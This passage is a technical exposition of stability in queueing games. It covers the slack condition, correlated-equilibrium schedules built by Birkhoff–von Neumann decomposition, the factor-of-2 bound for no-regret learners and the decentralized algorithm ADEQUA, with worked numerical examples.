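The condition is necessary because packets pile up without it. Let Q be the total number of packets in the k busiest queues. On average, λ₁ + … + λₖ new packets arrive at these queues in each step. The queues send at most k packets, to at most k servers, so they clear at most μ₁ + … + μₖ on average, even if a scheduler sees every backlog and picks the best assignment each time. If arrivals exceed that limit by δ, the expected value of Q grows by at least δ per step.

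If the two sums are equal, the expected value of Q never falls. If it also stayed bounded, then by the martingale convergence theorem Q, which is nonnegative, would settle on a finite limit with probability 1. Since Q is a whole number, it would eventually stop changing. But packets keep arriving and servers keep failing at random, so Q keeps changing. Its expected value therefore grows without bound, and the system is not strongly stable.

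The argument fails only when there is no randomness. A queue with λ = 1 and a server with μ = 1 can stay matched forever without a backlog, and Gaitonde and Tardos remove such pairs before applying the condition.

### Sharing the fast servers

The condition holds, for example, for three queues with arrival rates 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and three servers with rates 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The cumulative server rates are 0.9, 1.5 and 1.8, against cumulative arrival rates of 0.8, 1.4 and 1.7, so the slack is above 1. The simplest plan matches queues to servers by rank. The busiest queue then gets the fastest server, which has all the spare capacity. The other two queues get servers whose rates only equal their arrival rates, so their expected backlogs grow without bound.

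A better plan divides up the servers' time. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of steps that queue i spends at server j. At each step, every queue is assigned to one server and every server to one queue, so each row and column of P adds up to 1. A nonnegative matrix with this property is called *doubly stochastic*. While it has packets to send, queue i clears (Pμ)ᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼμⱼ packets per step, and the scheduler needs this rate to be above λᵢ for every queue.

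Such a P exists by a classical result about *majorization*. One list of numbers majorizes another if the two totals are equal and, for every k, the sum of its k largest entries is at least as large as the other's. Whenever μ′ majorizes λ, there is a doubly stochastic P with Pμ′ = λ. Roughly, λ is a more even version of μ′, and the rates can be evened out step by step by exchanging time between two queues at a time.

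The service rates add up to more than the arrival rates, so the result does not apply to them directly. Gaitonde and Tardos first multiply each service rate by a factor below 1 so that the reduced list μ′ majorizes λ. The result then gives a P with Pμ′ = λ, and because the real rates are higher than the reduced ones, Pμ is above λ in every entry.

Here is a P that works for the three queues:

| | Server with rate 0.9 | Server with rate 0.6 | Server with rate 0.3 | Cleared per step | Received per step |
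|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Queue 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Queue 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.3 |

### Steps without collisions

The matrix specifies how often each queue uses each server, but not when. If each queue drew a server from its own row independently, queues would often choose the same server, and together they would clear 1.40 packets per step while 1.7 arrive.

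The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem solves this problem. It states that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of *permutation matrices*, each of which assigns every queue to a different server. To find the weights, pick an assignment that uses only positive entries of P, subtract the smallest of those entries from all of them, and repeat with what is left. Each round turns at least one entry into zero, so the procedure ends. Sentenac and colleagues use a version that needs at most K² − K + 1 assignments for K servers, which is 7 for three servers. In the example, three are enough:

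| Weight | Queue 1 sends to | Queue 2 sends to | Queue 3 sends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 server | 0.6 server | 0.3 server |
| 0.3 | 0.6 server | 0.9 server | 0.3 server |
| 0.2 | 0.9 server | 0.3 server | 0.6 server |

In every step, the scheduler draws a random number between 0 and 1. All queues use the first assignment if the number is below 0.5, the second if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the third otherwise. No assignment sends two queues to the same server. A queue with a packet therefore clears it with probability (Pμ)ᵢ, whatever happened before, and its backlog is a random walk that drifts towards zero. The probability of a long backlog then shrinks geometrically with its length, so every moment of the backlog stays bounded and the system is strongly stable.

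The schedule ignores the backlogs, so a server stands idle when its assigned queue is empty, even if another queue could have used it. A scheduler that took the backlogs into account could keep the queues shorter but could not handle higher arrival rates, because the packet count above limits every scheduler.

### No queue gains by leaving

Sentenac and colleagues observe that this schedule is also a correlated equilibrium of the patient queuing game. Every queue has a cost of 0 under the schedule, which is the lowest possible cost in that game because an age is never negative and so cannot shrink forever.

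A queue cannot do better by deviating, whether it ignores the signal, reacts to its own history or coordinates with other queues. So a stable correlated equilibrium exists for any slack above 1, and no outcome is stable for any slack below 1, which makes the correlated price of stability 1. The ratio can be higher in other games, such as the linear congestion games of Christodoulou and Koutsoupias.

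The remark depends on how often the mediator sends signals. In Gaitonde and Tardos's patient game, the queues choose only once. Taken literally, a correlated equilibrium of that game would have a mediator who tells each queue, once before the first step, which distribution over servers to use. The schedule needs a new signal in every step, so it belongs to a larger game in which the queues can respond to each signal. This difference affects which systems are stable, as a small example shows.

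### What a shared coin adds

This example, which is not from Gaitonde and Tardos's papers, applies their growth-rate rule. Two queues each have arrival rate 0.9, and the servers have rates 1 and 0.82. The faster server's rate is 1, compared with an arrival rate of 0.9 for one queue, and the two servers' combined rate is 1.82, compared with 1.8 for both queues. The slack is the smaller of the two ratios, 1.82/1.8, or about 1.011.

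If a shared coin flip decides in each step which queue gets the fast server, each queue clears an average of (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91 packets per step. This is more than it receives, so the system is strongly stable. The average backlog is about 8 packets per queue.

Without the coin, suppose queue 1 sends to the fast server with probability p and queue 2 does so independently with probability q. Stability requires that neither queue falls behind when it has priority, and that the two combined don't fall behind.

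- Queue 1 alone clears 0.82 + 0.18p, which must be at least 0.9, so p must be at least 0.44. The same holds for q.
- The pair clears 0.82 + p + q − 1.82pq, which must be at least 1.8.

The pair's total is linear in each of p and q, so its maximum is at a corner of the allowed range. The best corner has one queue always at the fast server and the other there 44 percent of the time, for a total of only 1.46. No independent choice of distributions is stable, so no Nash equilibrium is stable. A mediator who makes only one recommendation can't help either, because it can only recommend a pair of independent distributions.

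To clear 1.8 packets per step out of a possible 1.82, the queues must almost never choose the same server. Independent queues can do this only if each stays at its own server, but then the queue at the slow server would receive 0.9 packets per step and clear only 0.82. The coin lets the queues take turns at the fast server without choosing it at the same time.

In one Nash equilibrium of this system, queue 2 always uses the fast server and queue 1 joins it 15 percent of the time. Both queues age by 0.058 per step, and after a thousand steps about 53 packets are waiting in each. The same arrangement becomes stable if the arrival rates are lowered to λ = 0.847, the highest rate at which any independent arrangement is stable. With the coin, the limit is 0.91, so on these servers even the best Nash equilibrium needs 0.91/0.847 ≈ 1.07 times as much capacity as coordinating with the coin does.

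For two equally busy queues and servers with rates 1 and μ, the same calculation gives a limit of (1 + μ)/2 with the coin and 1/(2 − μ) without it.

| Rate of the slow server | Highest λ with a shared coin | Highest λ with independent choices | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.556 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 1.125 |
| 0.82 | 0.910 | 0.847 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio peaks at μ = 0.5. When the two servers are equally fast, the coin does not help, because each queue can keep its own server.

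*On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2008) defines the *mediation value*, which compares the best correlated equilibrium with the best Nash equilibrium, and the *enforcement value*, which compares the optimum with the best correlated equilibrium. Both measure welfare. The same comparisons in terms of capacity, for the servers with rates 1 and 0.82, give a mediation value of 1.07 and an enforcement value of 1, so signals that agents are free to ignore do as well here as orders would.

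With more queues, there are more collisions to remove. Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) prove in *Extreme Equilibria* that in symmetric games with at least three agents, correlation can improve on any symmetric equilibrium in which the agents randomize. For example, randomly assigning one queue to each server improves on the uniform mixing of n queues over n perfect servers. Each queue still uses every server equally often, but it clears a packet in every step instead of about 63 percent of the time.

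### Obedience when backlogs are bounded

The equilibrium argument is short because the cost function counts only linear growth. A queue therefore gains nothing by leaving the schedule, but it may also lose nothing by deviating from it slightly.

In the example with the coin, suppose queue 1 sometimes goes to the fast server when the coin sends it to the slow one. Each time, the slow server stays empty and the pair loses 0.82 packets on average. Queue 1 can disobey up to 4.9 percent of its "slow" instructions before the pair's capacity falls below 1.8, and until then queue 1's cost stays at 0. If both queues disobey 4 percent of their "slow" instructions, however, the pair clears only 1.787 packets per step and both fall behind. This is not an equilibrium, because either queue could bring its cost back to 0 by disobeying less. But while both queues are stable, neither has an incentive to obey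 more often.

Large deviations do hurt the queue that makes them. If queue 1 always uses the fast server while queue 2 follows the coin, the two queues together clear only 1 + 0.41 = 1.41 packets per step. The oldest-first rule spreads the shortfall over both queues, so both age by 0.22 per step.

If the cost is not cut off at zero, as in the variant that Gaitonde and Tardos suggest, queues prefer a higher service ratio even above 1, and some stable schedules stop being equilibria. For example, consider again the servers with rates 1 and 0.82, with arrival rates of 0.5, and a schedule that permanently assigns queue 1 to the slow server and queue 2 to the fast one. Queue 1 has a service ratio of 1.64, which it could raise to 1.69 by sending 15 percent of its packets to the fast server.

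But a better-designed schedule is still an equilibrium after the change. With the coin, queue 1, queue 2 and the pair all have a ratio of 1.82. If queue 1 deviates, queue 2's ratio with priority stays the same, and the pair's ratio can't rise because both servers were already in use in every step. So any group that does worse than before must include queue 1, and queue 1 can't gain.

The same reasoning works in general if the scheduler divides capacity in proportion to arrival rates. Let k be the largest number of queues for which the slack condition is tightest. The rates of the k fastest servers then majorize η times the arrival rates of the k busiest queues, so some schedule gives each of these queues a service ratio of exactly η. These queues can't do better as a group, since k queues can never clear more than the k fastest servers provide. The scheduler then treats the remaining queues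 and servers in the same way. The correlated price of stability is therefore still 1 in this game, even though queues are no longer indifferent between obeying and deviating.

### Queues that care about delay

Delay is harder to deal with, because a queue that minimizes its average wait must count short backlogs as well as long ones. Consider two queues with arrival rate 0.1 and servers with rates 1 and 0.5. Under the coin, each queue clears a packet with probability 0.75. The other queue is usually empty, so it leaves the fast server free in about 93 percent of steps. A queue minimizing its wait would ignore the coin and always use the fast server, so the schedule is no longer an equilibrium, although this lightly loaded system remains stable under that deviation.

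Close to capacity, a queue's incentive to disobey depends on the ages of the packets. In the example with rates 1 and 0.82, a queue told to use the slow server clears a packet with probability 0.82. At the fast server, it would clear one whenever its packet is older than its rival's. If it has had bad luck for a while and believes its packet is older with probability above 0.82, disobeying improves its chance in that step. It is less clear whether it also gains in the long run, because the rival's packets then get older and win later conflicts.

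So the proof does not carry over to queues that minimize delay. Some other correlated equilibrium might still be stable for them at every slack above 1, but the fact that no queue can have a growth rate below 0 doesn't help to find it.

In a related model, a mediator can have no influence when waiting is penalized. *Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems* (2023) studies a game in which players choose when to send their jobs during a period, and are penalized for waiting and for jobs that miss the deadline. If there are more jobs than time slots and the lateness penalty is large enough, the game has only one coarse correlated equilibrium, in which everyone sends as early as possible. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so no shared signal can change the outcome. In this overloaded case, however, even a central scheduler could not serve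 all jobs on time. When the jobs fit into the period, there are several equilibria, and a signal could at least select among them.

A mediator also needs to know how much agents care about delay. *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) studies this at airports, where a coordinator limits how many aircraft each airline may move from the gates and the airlines decide which ones. The coordinator recommends specific aircraft, and an airline follows the advice only if this lowers its own expected cost. Because the coordinator has only an estimate of those costs, Im and colleagues require each recommendation to be better than the alternatives by a safety margin. Greater confidence that airlines will comply requires a larger margin, which leaves fewer recommendations to choose from. In their simulations, the recommendations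 cut accumulated delay by up to about 8.9 percent compared with first-come-first-served.

The queueing schedule has no such margin, because a queue that occasionally disobeys has the same cost of 0 as one that obeys. However, the only thing the mediator needs to know about the queues' preferences is that they dislike linear growth, though it does need other information.

### What the schedule requires

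The queues need a shared random number in every step. It can be public, since no queue gains by deviating even if it knows the other queues' instructions. In general, a mediator may have to keep instructions private, because an agent who knew the others' instructions might prefer to disobey. The queues can do without a mediator if they all use the same random number generator, seed, list of assignments and numbering of the queues.

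The agents could agree on the seed by talking beforehand. *Correlation Without Mediation* (Ben-Porath, 1998) gives conditions under which agents can approximate a correlated equilibrium by talking before play starts. For each player, there must be two Nash equilibria that give that player different payoffs, and the correlated equilibrium must give each player a higher payoff than its worst Nash equilibrium. With a common seed, one conversation is enough for all later steps, as long as the queues stay synchronized.

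The queues also need a common clock. If one queue's clock is a step behind the other's, that queue uses the previous coin flip, which is independent of the current one. In the example with arrival rates of 0.9, the queues then choose the same server half the time and together clear 0.75 × 1.82 = 1.365 packets per step on average. Each queue still uses each server equally often, but its backlog grows by more than 0.2 packets per step.

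Finally, whoever draws up the schedule must know all the arrival and service rates, and must know them more accurately when there is less spare capacity. With service rates of 1 and 0.82 and arrival rates of 0.9, the coin can be biased, as long as each queue gets the fast server in more than 44 percent of steps. The schedule for three queues tolerates less error, because queue 1 clears 0.81 packets per step and receives 0.8. If the fast server's true rate were 0.88 instead of 0.9, queue 1 would clear only 0.796 and its backlog would grow. The slack would still be above 1, so another schedule would keep the system stable, but the queues would have to know the correct rate to find it.

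## Learners that judge each step need twice the capacity

A patient queue's best strategy and a shared schedule both depend on rates that the queues cannot observe. Each queue sees only which of its own packets cleared. In their first paper on the model, Gaitonde and Tardos studied queues that run standard no-regret algorithms on this feedback alone. They proved that such a system is strongly stable if the slack is above 2 and servers take the oldest packet first, and that no smaller factor is enough in general.

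### How a queue can learn from its own packets

*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) describes a family of algorithms that suit a queue. The simplest, EXP3, keeps a weight for every server and usually picks a server with probability proportional to its weight. With a small probability it ignores the weights and picks uniformly at random, so it keeps testing servers that have done badly.

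If the packet clears, EXP3 raises the weight of the server it used, by more if it was unlikely to choose that server. A success counts as 2 if EXP3 chose the server with probability 0.5, and as 20 if it chose the server with probability 0.05. The second server is chosen one-tenth as often, so on average each server's estimated score equals the number of packets the queue would have cleared there.

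These estimates fluctuate a lot. Auer and colleagues calculate that the regret of EXP3 over w steps might be as large as w^(3/4) in a bad run, although its expected regret grows only like √w. Their variant EXP3.P therefore adds a bonus to each server's score, which is larger for servers it rarely tries. EXP3.P.1 restarts EXP3.P in runs that double in length, so the queue does not need to know in advance how long it will run. With m servers, the regret of EXP3.P.1 after w steps is at most of order √(m w ln(mw/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the sequence of rewards.

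The constants in this bound are large, so a proof that relies on it needs very long windows. For two servers and δ = 0.01, the bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.25 packets per step after a million steps, 0.027 after a hundred million and 0.003 after ten billion. It covers the worst possible sequence of rewards, so it is a poor estimate of the regret in a typical run.

### Low regret in every window

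Regret is measured separately at each step, so it leaves out how a queue's choice changes its priority in later conflicts. The stability proof requires this regret to be low in every long window of w steps, whatever happened before. Palma Foster and Tardos build this requirement into their definition of a no-regret learner for several queues. Low regret since the first step would not be enough, because a queue that did well early on could then choose badly for a long time and still have low total regret. A queue can meet the stricter condition by restarting its algorithm at regular intervals much shorter than the window.

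### A server either clears old packets or is free for them

The proof tracks *old* packets, which are those that arrived before a fixed time earlier than the start of the window. Let J be the set of queues that still hold an old packet at the end of the window. Packets that arrive during the window are not old, so every queue in J held an old packet at every step of the window.

Let Rⱼ be the number of steps in which server j would succeed if it had a packet. This is about μⱼw for a long window. In each of these steps, one of two things happens:

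- At least one old packet reaches server j. The server takes the oldest packet it receives, so it clears an old one.
- No old packet reaches server j. Any queue in J could then have sent its own old packet there, and it would have cleared.

Let Gⱼ be the number of old packets that server j clears. A queue in J that always sent to server j would have cleared at least Rⱼ − Gⱼ packets. If its regret is low, it must have cleared about that many with the choices it actually made. Leaving the regret aside and summing over J, the total number G of old packets that the system clears satisfies

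G ≥ |J| (Rⱼ − Gⱼ) for every server j.

Now average this over the k fastest servers, where k = min(m, |J|), and let R be the sum of Rⱼ over these servers. The k servers together clear at most G old packets, so

G ≥ (|J|/k)(R − G), and therefore G ≥ R · |J| / (|J| + min(m, |J|)).

The fraction is at least 1/2 because min(m, |J|) is at most |J|.

Suppose that three queues hold old packets throughout a window of 1,000 steps, and that there are two servers with rates 0.8 and 0.6. The servers would succeed 800 and 600 times, so R = 1,400. The fraction is 3/5, so the queues clear at least 840 old packets. In the worst case, each server is free of old packets in 280 of its successful steps, and each queue clears exactly 280 packets, so no queue would have cleared more by always using one server. With two queues in J, the fraction falls to 1/2, and the queues might clear only 700.

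The factor of 2 in the theorem comes from the case |J| ≤ m. By the definition of slack, the |J| fastest servers have a total rate of at least ηλ(J), where λ(J) is the total arrival rate of the queues in J. So the system clears at least about (η/2)λ(J)w old packets in the window, while λ(J)w new packets arrive at those queues. If η is above 2, the system clears old packets faster than new ones arrive.

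This resembles the short argument that gave a factor of 2 for patient equilibria. In that argument, a server's unused capacity was valuable to a queue because the whole group would clear more, whereas here the queue itself would have cleared the packet in that same step, which is what its algorithm measures.

### From old packets to bounded backlogs

We still have to show that the ages stay bounded, and a single definition of "old" isn't enough for that. Let Tᵢ be the age of queue i's oldest packet. For a threshold τ, consider the weighted age above the threshold,

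Σᵢ λᵢ max(Tᵢ − τ, 0).

As in the growth-rate proof for patient queues, each step of waiting adds λᵢ to this quantity for every queue i above the threshold, and each packet cleared subtracts 1 on average. The count of old packets then implies that the quantity falls by at least about (η/2 − 1)λ(J)w in a window, as long as the same queues stay above the threshold.

The exception is a threshold close to some queue's age. A queue may start the window above it and end below, or the reverse, and then the set J does not describe who was competing. A queue could hover around one particular threshold for a long time, so a proof that used only that threshold would fail. But in any one window, the number of thresholds that lie this close to some queue's age is bounded on average, however old the packets are. Gaitonde and Tardos's proof uses a quadratic function of the ages, which we get by summing over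 all thresholds τ = 1, 2, 3, …:

Φ = ½ Σᵢ λᵢ Tᵢ(Tᵢ − 1).

If the oldest packet in the system has age T, then about T thresholds lie below it. All but a bounded number of these thresholds each reduce the potential Φ by an amount proportional to w per window. Φ therefore falls by about a constant times wT per window, minus a constant that does not depend on T, so it decreases overall once T is large enough.

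The fall in Φ grows with T, and Φ is at most a constant times T². √Φ is therefore roughly proportional to the ages, and it falls by a constant amount per window on average whenever it is large. The learning algorithms may fail in some windows, but ages rise by at most one per step, so √Φ rises by at most a constant times w in such a window. If the failure probability δ is small enough, the average change is still negative.

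A quantity that falls on average whenever it is large can still have an unbounded expected value. Pemantle and Rosenthal (1998), in *Moment conditions for a sequence with negative drift to be uniformly bounded*, give an example, which they credit to Madhu Sudan. At time n, a process is either at 0 or at n. From n it moves up to n + 1 with probability 1 − 2/n and drops to 0 with probability 2/n, so it loses more than 1 per step on average. From 0 it jumps to n + 1 with probability 1/n. With the right starting values, the process is at n with probability 1/3 at every time n, so its expected value is n/3, which grows without bound. The rare jumps from 0 offset the negative drift because they keep getting longer.

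Their theorem rules this out with a condition on the size of the changes. Suppose that whenever the process is above some level, it falls by at least a fixed amount on average, and that for some p > 2, the p-th moment of each change is at most a fixed constant, whatever the history. Then the r-th moment of the process stays bounded for every r below p − 1. Pemantle and Rosenthal show that p = 2 is not enough, so the average of the process can be unbounded even when its changes have bounded variance. The theorem, which was motivated by the stability of queueing networks, does not require the changes to be independent.

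Large downward changes can also let a process's expected value grow without bound. Pemantle and Rosenthal describe a process that does this by climbing by 1 in almost every step and occasionally collapsing to 0, even though its average change is negative and no upward step is larger than 1. The queues' ages also fall in jumps. When a queue with λ = 0.01 clears a packet, its age can drop by several hundred steps, because the next packet may have arrived that much later. But the gaps between arrivals have a geometric distribution, whose moments are all finite, so the condition on √Φ holds for every p and the theorem bounds every moment of the ages. At most one packet arrives at a queue per step, so every moment of the backlogs is bounded too, and the system is strongly stable.

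The proof gives no useful estimate of queue lengths. It compares ages only at the ends of windows, so its bound on the ages is at least on the order of one window. When the slack is only slightly above 2, the windows must be long enough to make the regret per step tiny, which can take hundreds of millions of steps with the guarantee for EXP3.P.1.

### Queues that crowd the fast server without regret

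Gaitonde and Tardos use a system of n queues and n servers to show that the factor of 2 is tight. Every queue has arrival rate (n + 1)/n², one server has rate 1, and each of the other servers has rate (n − 1)/n². Suppose every queue always sends to the fast server.

That server clears one packet every step. The queues have equal arrival rates, and the oldest-first rule favors whichever has fallen behind, so each clears 1/n packets per step. If a queue had sent to a slow server instead, it would have had that server to itself but cleared slightly fewer packets per step, (n − 1)/n² = 1/n − 1/n². So no queue has any regret, but together they receive 1 + 1/n packets per step and clear only 1.

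| Queues and servers | Arrival rate of each queue | Cleared per queue and step | Rate of each slow server | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1.96 |

With ten queues, about 10 packets are waiting in each queue after a thousand steps, and the oldest are about 90 steps old. The nine slow servers could have cleared another 0.81 packets per step, but they receive none. As n grows, the slow servers' share of the total capacity approaches half, and the slack approaches 2.

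The example leaves a margin of 1/n² on each side of 1/n. If the arrival rates are only just above 1/n and the slow servers only just below it, the same argument works with slack arbitrarily close to 2 − 1/n. A slightly more careful version of the proof shows that no system with n queues needs more than that. The original proof counted only the steps in which server j was free of old packets. By always sending to server j, the queue would also have cleared the packets that it did clear there. Adding these replaces the fraction |J|/(|J| + k) by |J|/(|J| + k − 1), which is at least 1/(2 − 1/n). With n = 1 this bound is 1, so a single learning queue needs no spare capacity, since it only has to find the fastest server.

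The capacity factors for patient equilibria and for no-regret learners with the same number of queues are then:

| Number of queues | Any patient Nash equilibrium | Any no-regret learners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 1.99 |
| n → ∞ | 1.58 | 2 |

The right-hand column holds for every low-regret algorithm, including the worst one. A particular algorithm could reach a better arrangement, since the no-regret condition alone does not determine how the queues behave in the ten-queue system. There is some evidence that the bad case is realistic, as Gaitonde and Tardos report that EXP3 seems to behave this way on their example with two queues of arrival rate 0.51.

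### Why packets need timestamps

The proof relies on the fact that, under the oldest-first rule, an old packet would have cleared at any server that no other old packet had reached. This no longer holds if servers pick at random, because the old packet may have to compete with many young ones.

A system with one busy queue and many quiet ones illustrates the damage. The busy queue has arrival rate 0.2, and 1,000 quiet queues have arrival rate 0.0009 each, or 0.9 in total. One server has rate 1, and 100 others have rate 0.05 each. The slack is 5 because the fastest server has five times the rate of the busiest queue, and the condition is looser for every larger group.

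Suppose servers pick packets at random and all queues send to the fast server. The quiet queues keep up with their arrivals and clear 0.9 packets per step, which leaves 0.1 for the busy queue. The busy queue receives 0.2, so its backlog grows by about 100 packets every thousand steps. It has no reason to leave, because a slow server would clear only 0.05. About 14 quiet queues have a packet to send at any moment, and each clears its packet about 6.5 percent of the time, which also beats a slow server. So no queue has regret, and the 100 slow servers stay idle although together they could clear 5 packets per step.

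Under the oldest-first rule, the theorem guarantees that this system is stable, because its slack of 5 is far above 2.

With random service, no fixed slack is enough for every number of queues n, because the slack that can still fail grows like n^(1/3). Ignoring constants, a slack of 10 could be too little for a thousand queues and 100 for a million. With timestamps, a slack just above 2 is enough for any number of queues.

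The timestamps must also be accurate. The model assumes each packet's age is known, but a selfish queue that could backdate its packets would win more conflicts.

### Which game the learners are playing

In the system with ten queues and a slack of 1.65, every Nash equilibrium of the patient game is stable, because patient queues need a slack of only 1.54. The learners that crowd the fast server therefore do worse than patient queues would in any equilibrium.

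Two of the ten queues could fix this if each sent 60 percent of its packets to its own slow server while the other eight always used the fast one. All ten together could then clear 1.108 packets per step, more than the 1.1 that arrive, and every smaller group could also keep up if it had priority. The system would be stable, so every queue would have a cost of 0 and the arrangement would be a Nash equilibrium of the patient game.

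The two queues that make this possible have regret. Each has to clear 0.11 packets per step to keep up. It spends 60 percent of steps at its slow server with a success rate of 0.09, which accounts for about 0.054 of the 0.11. The other 0.056 comes from the fast server in the remaining 40 percent of steps, so its success rate there is about 0.14. By the one-step measure, the queue could have cleared about 30 more packets per thousand steps by always using the fast server, even though it has already cleared everything it received. An algorithm that removes this regret sends the queue back to the fast server, and all ten queues start to fall behind again.

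In ordinary repeated games, where rounds are independent, learning is much less likely to invalidate predictions based on equilibria. In *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2007) proposed replacing the assumption that players reach a Nash equilibrium with the weaker one that they minimize their own regret. Gaitonde and Tardos note that bounds on the price of anarchy often carry over to no-regret learners in these games. Learners observe the game's own payoffs, so the inequalities that hold for each player at an equilibrium also hold on average for players without regret.

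The queues observe the payoffs of a one-step game. If ten queues hold equally old packets, sending all of them to the fast server is a Nash equilibrium of that step, because each queue clears a packet with probability 0.1 there and 0.09 elsewhere. This equilibrium clears 1 packet, and the optimum clears 1.81. The no-regret learners thus behave much as equilibrium theory predicts for the one-step game. The figure of 1.58 applies to the patient game, whose costs include the later effects of each choice. In their 2023 paper, Gaitonde and Tardos attribute the difference to myopia.

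An operator can therefore safely use the price of anarchy to predict the outcome of learning only if the learners are rewarded for the same thing that the game counts as a payoff. If an operator relied on the figure of 1.58 and gave these ten queues 1.65 times the necessary capacity, that would be enough for any equilibrium among patient queues, but too little if the queues all ran a standard learning algorithm and ended up at the fast server.

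## Learning algorithms that reach the coordinated limit

No-regret learners need a slack of 2 because they judge each step by itself, while patient queues in equilibrium need at most 1.58. Policy regret measures a queue's choices over the long run, including their effect on the queue's own priority and on its rivals. Even so, Sentenac and colleagues prove that no slack below 2 guarantees stability in every system whose queues have low policy regret.

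### Patient learners can still fall behind

The construction uses four queues and four identical servers. Each queue has arrival rate 0.25 and each server has rate 0.35, so the slack is 1.4. The queues follow a plan that divides time into increasingly long windows, each with two stages.

- In the first stage, which takes up 62 percent of the window, queues 1 and 2 go to the same server, and queues 3 and 4 share another. Both pairs move on to the next server at every step.
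- In the second stage, the four queues go to four different servers, and again everyone moves on by one server per step.

In the first stage, each queue clears 0.175 packets per step, so its backlog grows by 0.075 per step. In the second, it clears 0.35 and its backlog shrinks by 0.10. Averaged over the whole window, it clears 0.2415 packets per step, so its backlog grows by about 8.5 packets per thousand steps.

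Now suppose queue 1 leaves the plan and always uses one server. Because the others rotate, it makes no difference which server it picks.

In the first stage, queues 3 and 4 are at this server in one step out of four. Queue 1 loses to them because its packets are soon younger than theirs. Even if it always beats its former partner, it clears 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.26 packets per step. In the second stage, queue 3 or 4 is there in half the steps. Queue 1 falls back until its packets are as old as theirs, and from then on the three queues age together. Queues 1, 3 and 4 clear a total of 0.61 packets per step in the first stage and 0.875 in the second. The average over both stages is 0.712, or 0.237 per queue, slightly less than the 0.2415 that queue 1 would have cleared under the plan. Queue 1 therefore has no policy regret, although its backlog grows without bound.

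The first stage must take up more than 57 percent of the window so that the backlogs grow, and less than 67 percent so that no queue gains by leaving the plan. Such a range exists for n queues whenever the slack is below 2 − 2/n, which is 1.5 for four queues and 1.98 for a hundred.

The short version of the proof uses a higher service rate, 0.4375 for four queues, which gives a slack of 1.75. At that rate, each queue gains about 0.031 packets per step in the first stage and loses 0.1875 in the second, so the backlogs grow only if the first stage takes up more than about 86 percent of the window. But a queue that moved to a fixed server would then clear everything it received, so these rates do not work. The conditions in the full proof allow the lower rate used here, so the result still holds.

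With ten queues of arrival rate 0.1 and ten servers of rate 0.17, the slack is 1.7. Ten patient queues need a slack of only 1.54 for every Nash equilibrium of the patient game to be stable, yet a plan of this kind still leaves all ten queues falling behind. The theorem about Nash equilibria does not apply because it assumes that the queues randomize independently, and here their choices are correlated.

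The example depends on the fact that policy regret is measured only against fixed distributions. In the first stage two of the four servers are always empty, so queue 1 could double what it clears by staying one server ahead of its partner and having a server to itself. But this strategy changes from step to step, so it is not among the alternatives. The plan therefore resembles a coarse correlated equilibrium more than a correlated one.

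Low policy regret is also compatible with good play. A queue cannot clear more packets than it receives, so any arrangement that keeps all queues stable leaves them without policy regret. The same plan without its first stage is one such arrangement. Sentenac and colleagues give an example, which they call very specific, of unstable play without policy regret. They infer that queues must cooperate to be stable at a slack below 2, but they prove only that low policy regret alone does not guarantee stability there. A particular patient algorithm might still keep the queues stable.

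### What the queues share in ADEQUA

Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm, ADEQUA (A DEcentralized QUeuing Algorithm), lets queues cooperate without communicating. It imitates the central schedule, in which a matrix P gives each queue its share of time at each server and a random number selects one collision-free assignment per step. But the queues must learn the rates themselves, and each must compute the schedule on its own.

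Before the start, every queue is told the number of queues, its own index, and a shared random seed. The queues also need a common clock.

At each step, all queues generate the same random number from the seed and use it to decide whether to explore or follow their current schedule. With n queues and m servers, they explore at step t with probability (n + m)/t^(1/5), or always while this exceeds 1. Four queues and four servers explore in all of the first 32,768 steps, in about half the steps around the millionth, and in 8 percent of steps around the ten billionth.

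All queues explore at the same time. If one queue tested a server while another followed its schedule there, the tester would lose some conflicts to older packets and count those losses as server failures.

### Estimating servers and rivals

In an exploration step, the shared random number selects one of n + m tests. In m of them, the queues go to different servers and record whether their packets clear. Since no two queues collide, each queue's success rate at a server is an unbiased estimate of that server's service rate.

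The other n tests measure arrival rates, which are harder to learn because a queue cannot see its rivals' packets and has to infer their rates from the conflicts it loses. The queues pair up on a schedule in which every queue eventually meets every other, and each pair goes to its own randomly chosen server. A queue sends a packet only if one has arrived in that step, and it sends this newest packet instead of its oldest. If both queues in a pair send packets, the packets are equally old and the server picks one with equal probability.

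So when queue i sends a packet, it meets one from queue j with probability λⱼ and loses half of these conflicts. Its success rate is

S = (1 − λⱼ/2) μ̄,

where μ̄ is the average service rate, and solving for λⱼ gives λⱼ = 2 − 2S/μ̄. If μ̄ is 0.5 and the queue succeeds 40 percent of the time, its rival's arrival rate is 0.4. An error of 0.01 in S shifts this estimate by 0.04, so arrival rates take more data than service rates.

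The test also works without the coin flip. If the queues do not know how servers break ties, queue j can instead send a packet from the previous step. That packet always wins, so queue i succeeds with probability (1 − λⱼ)μ̄. Queue j must then know one step ahead that a test is coming, which it can work out from the shared seed.

After t steps, a queue with arrival rate λ has tested each server at least about λt^(4/5) times. For λ = 0.3 and a million steps, that is about 19,000 tests, and the typical error in an estimated service rate is below 0.004.

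### Turning slightly different estimates into one schedule

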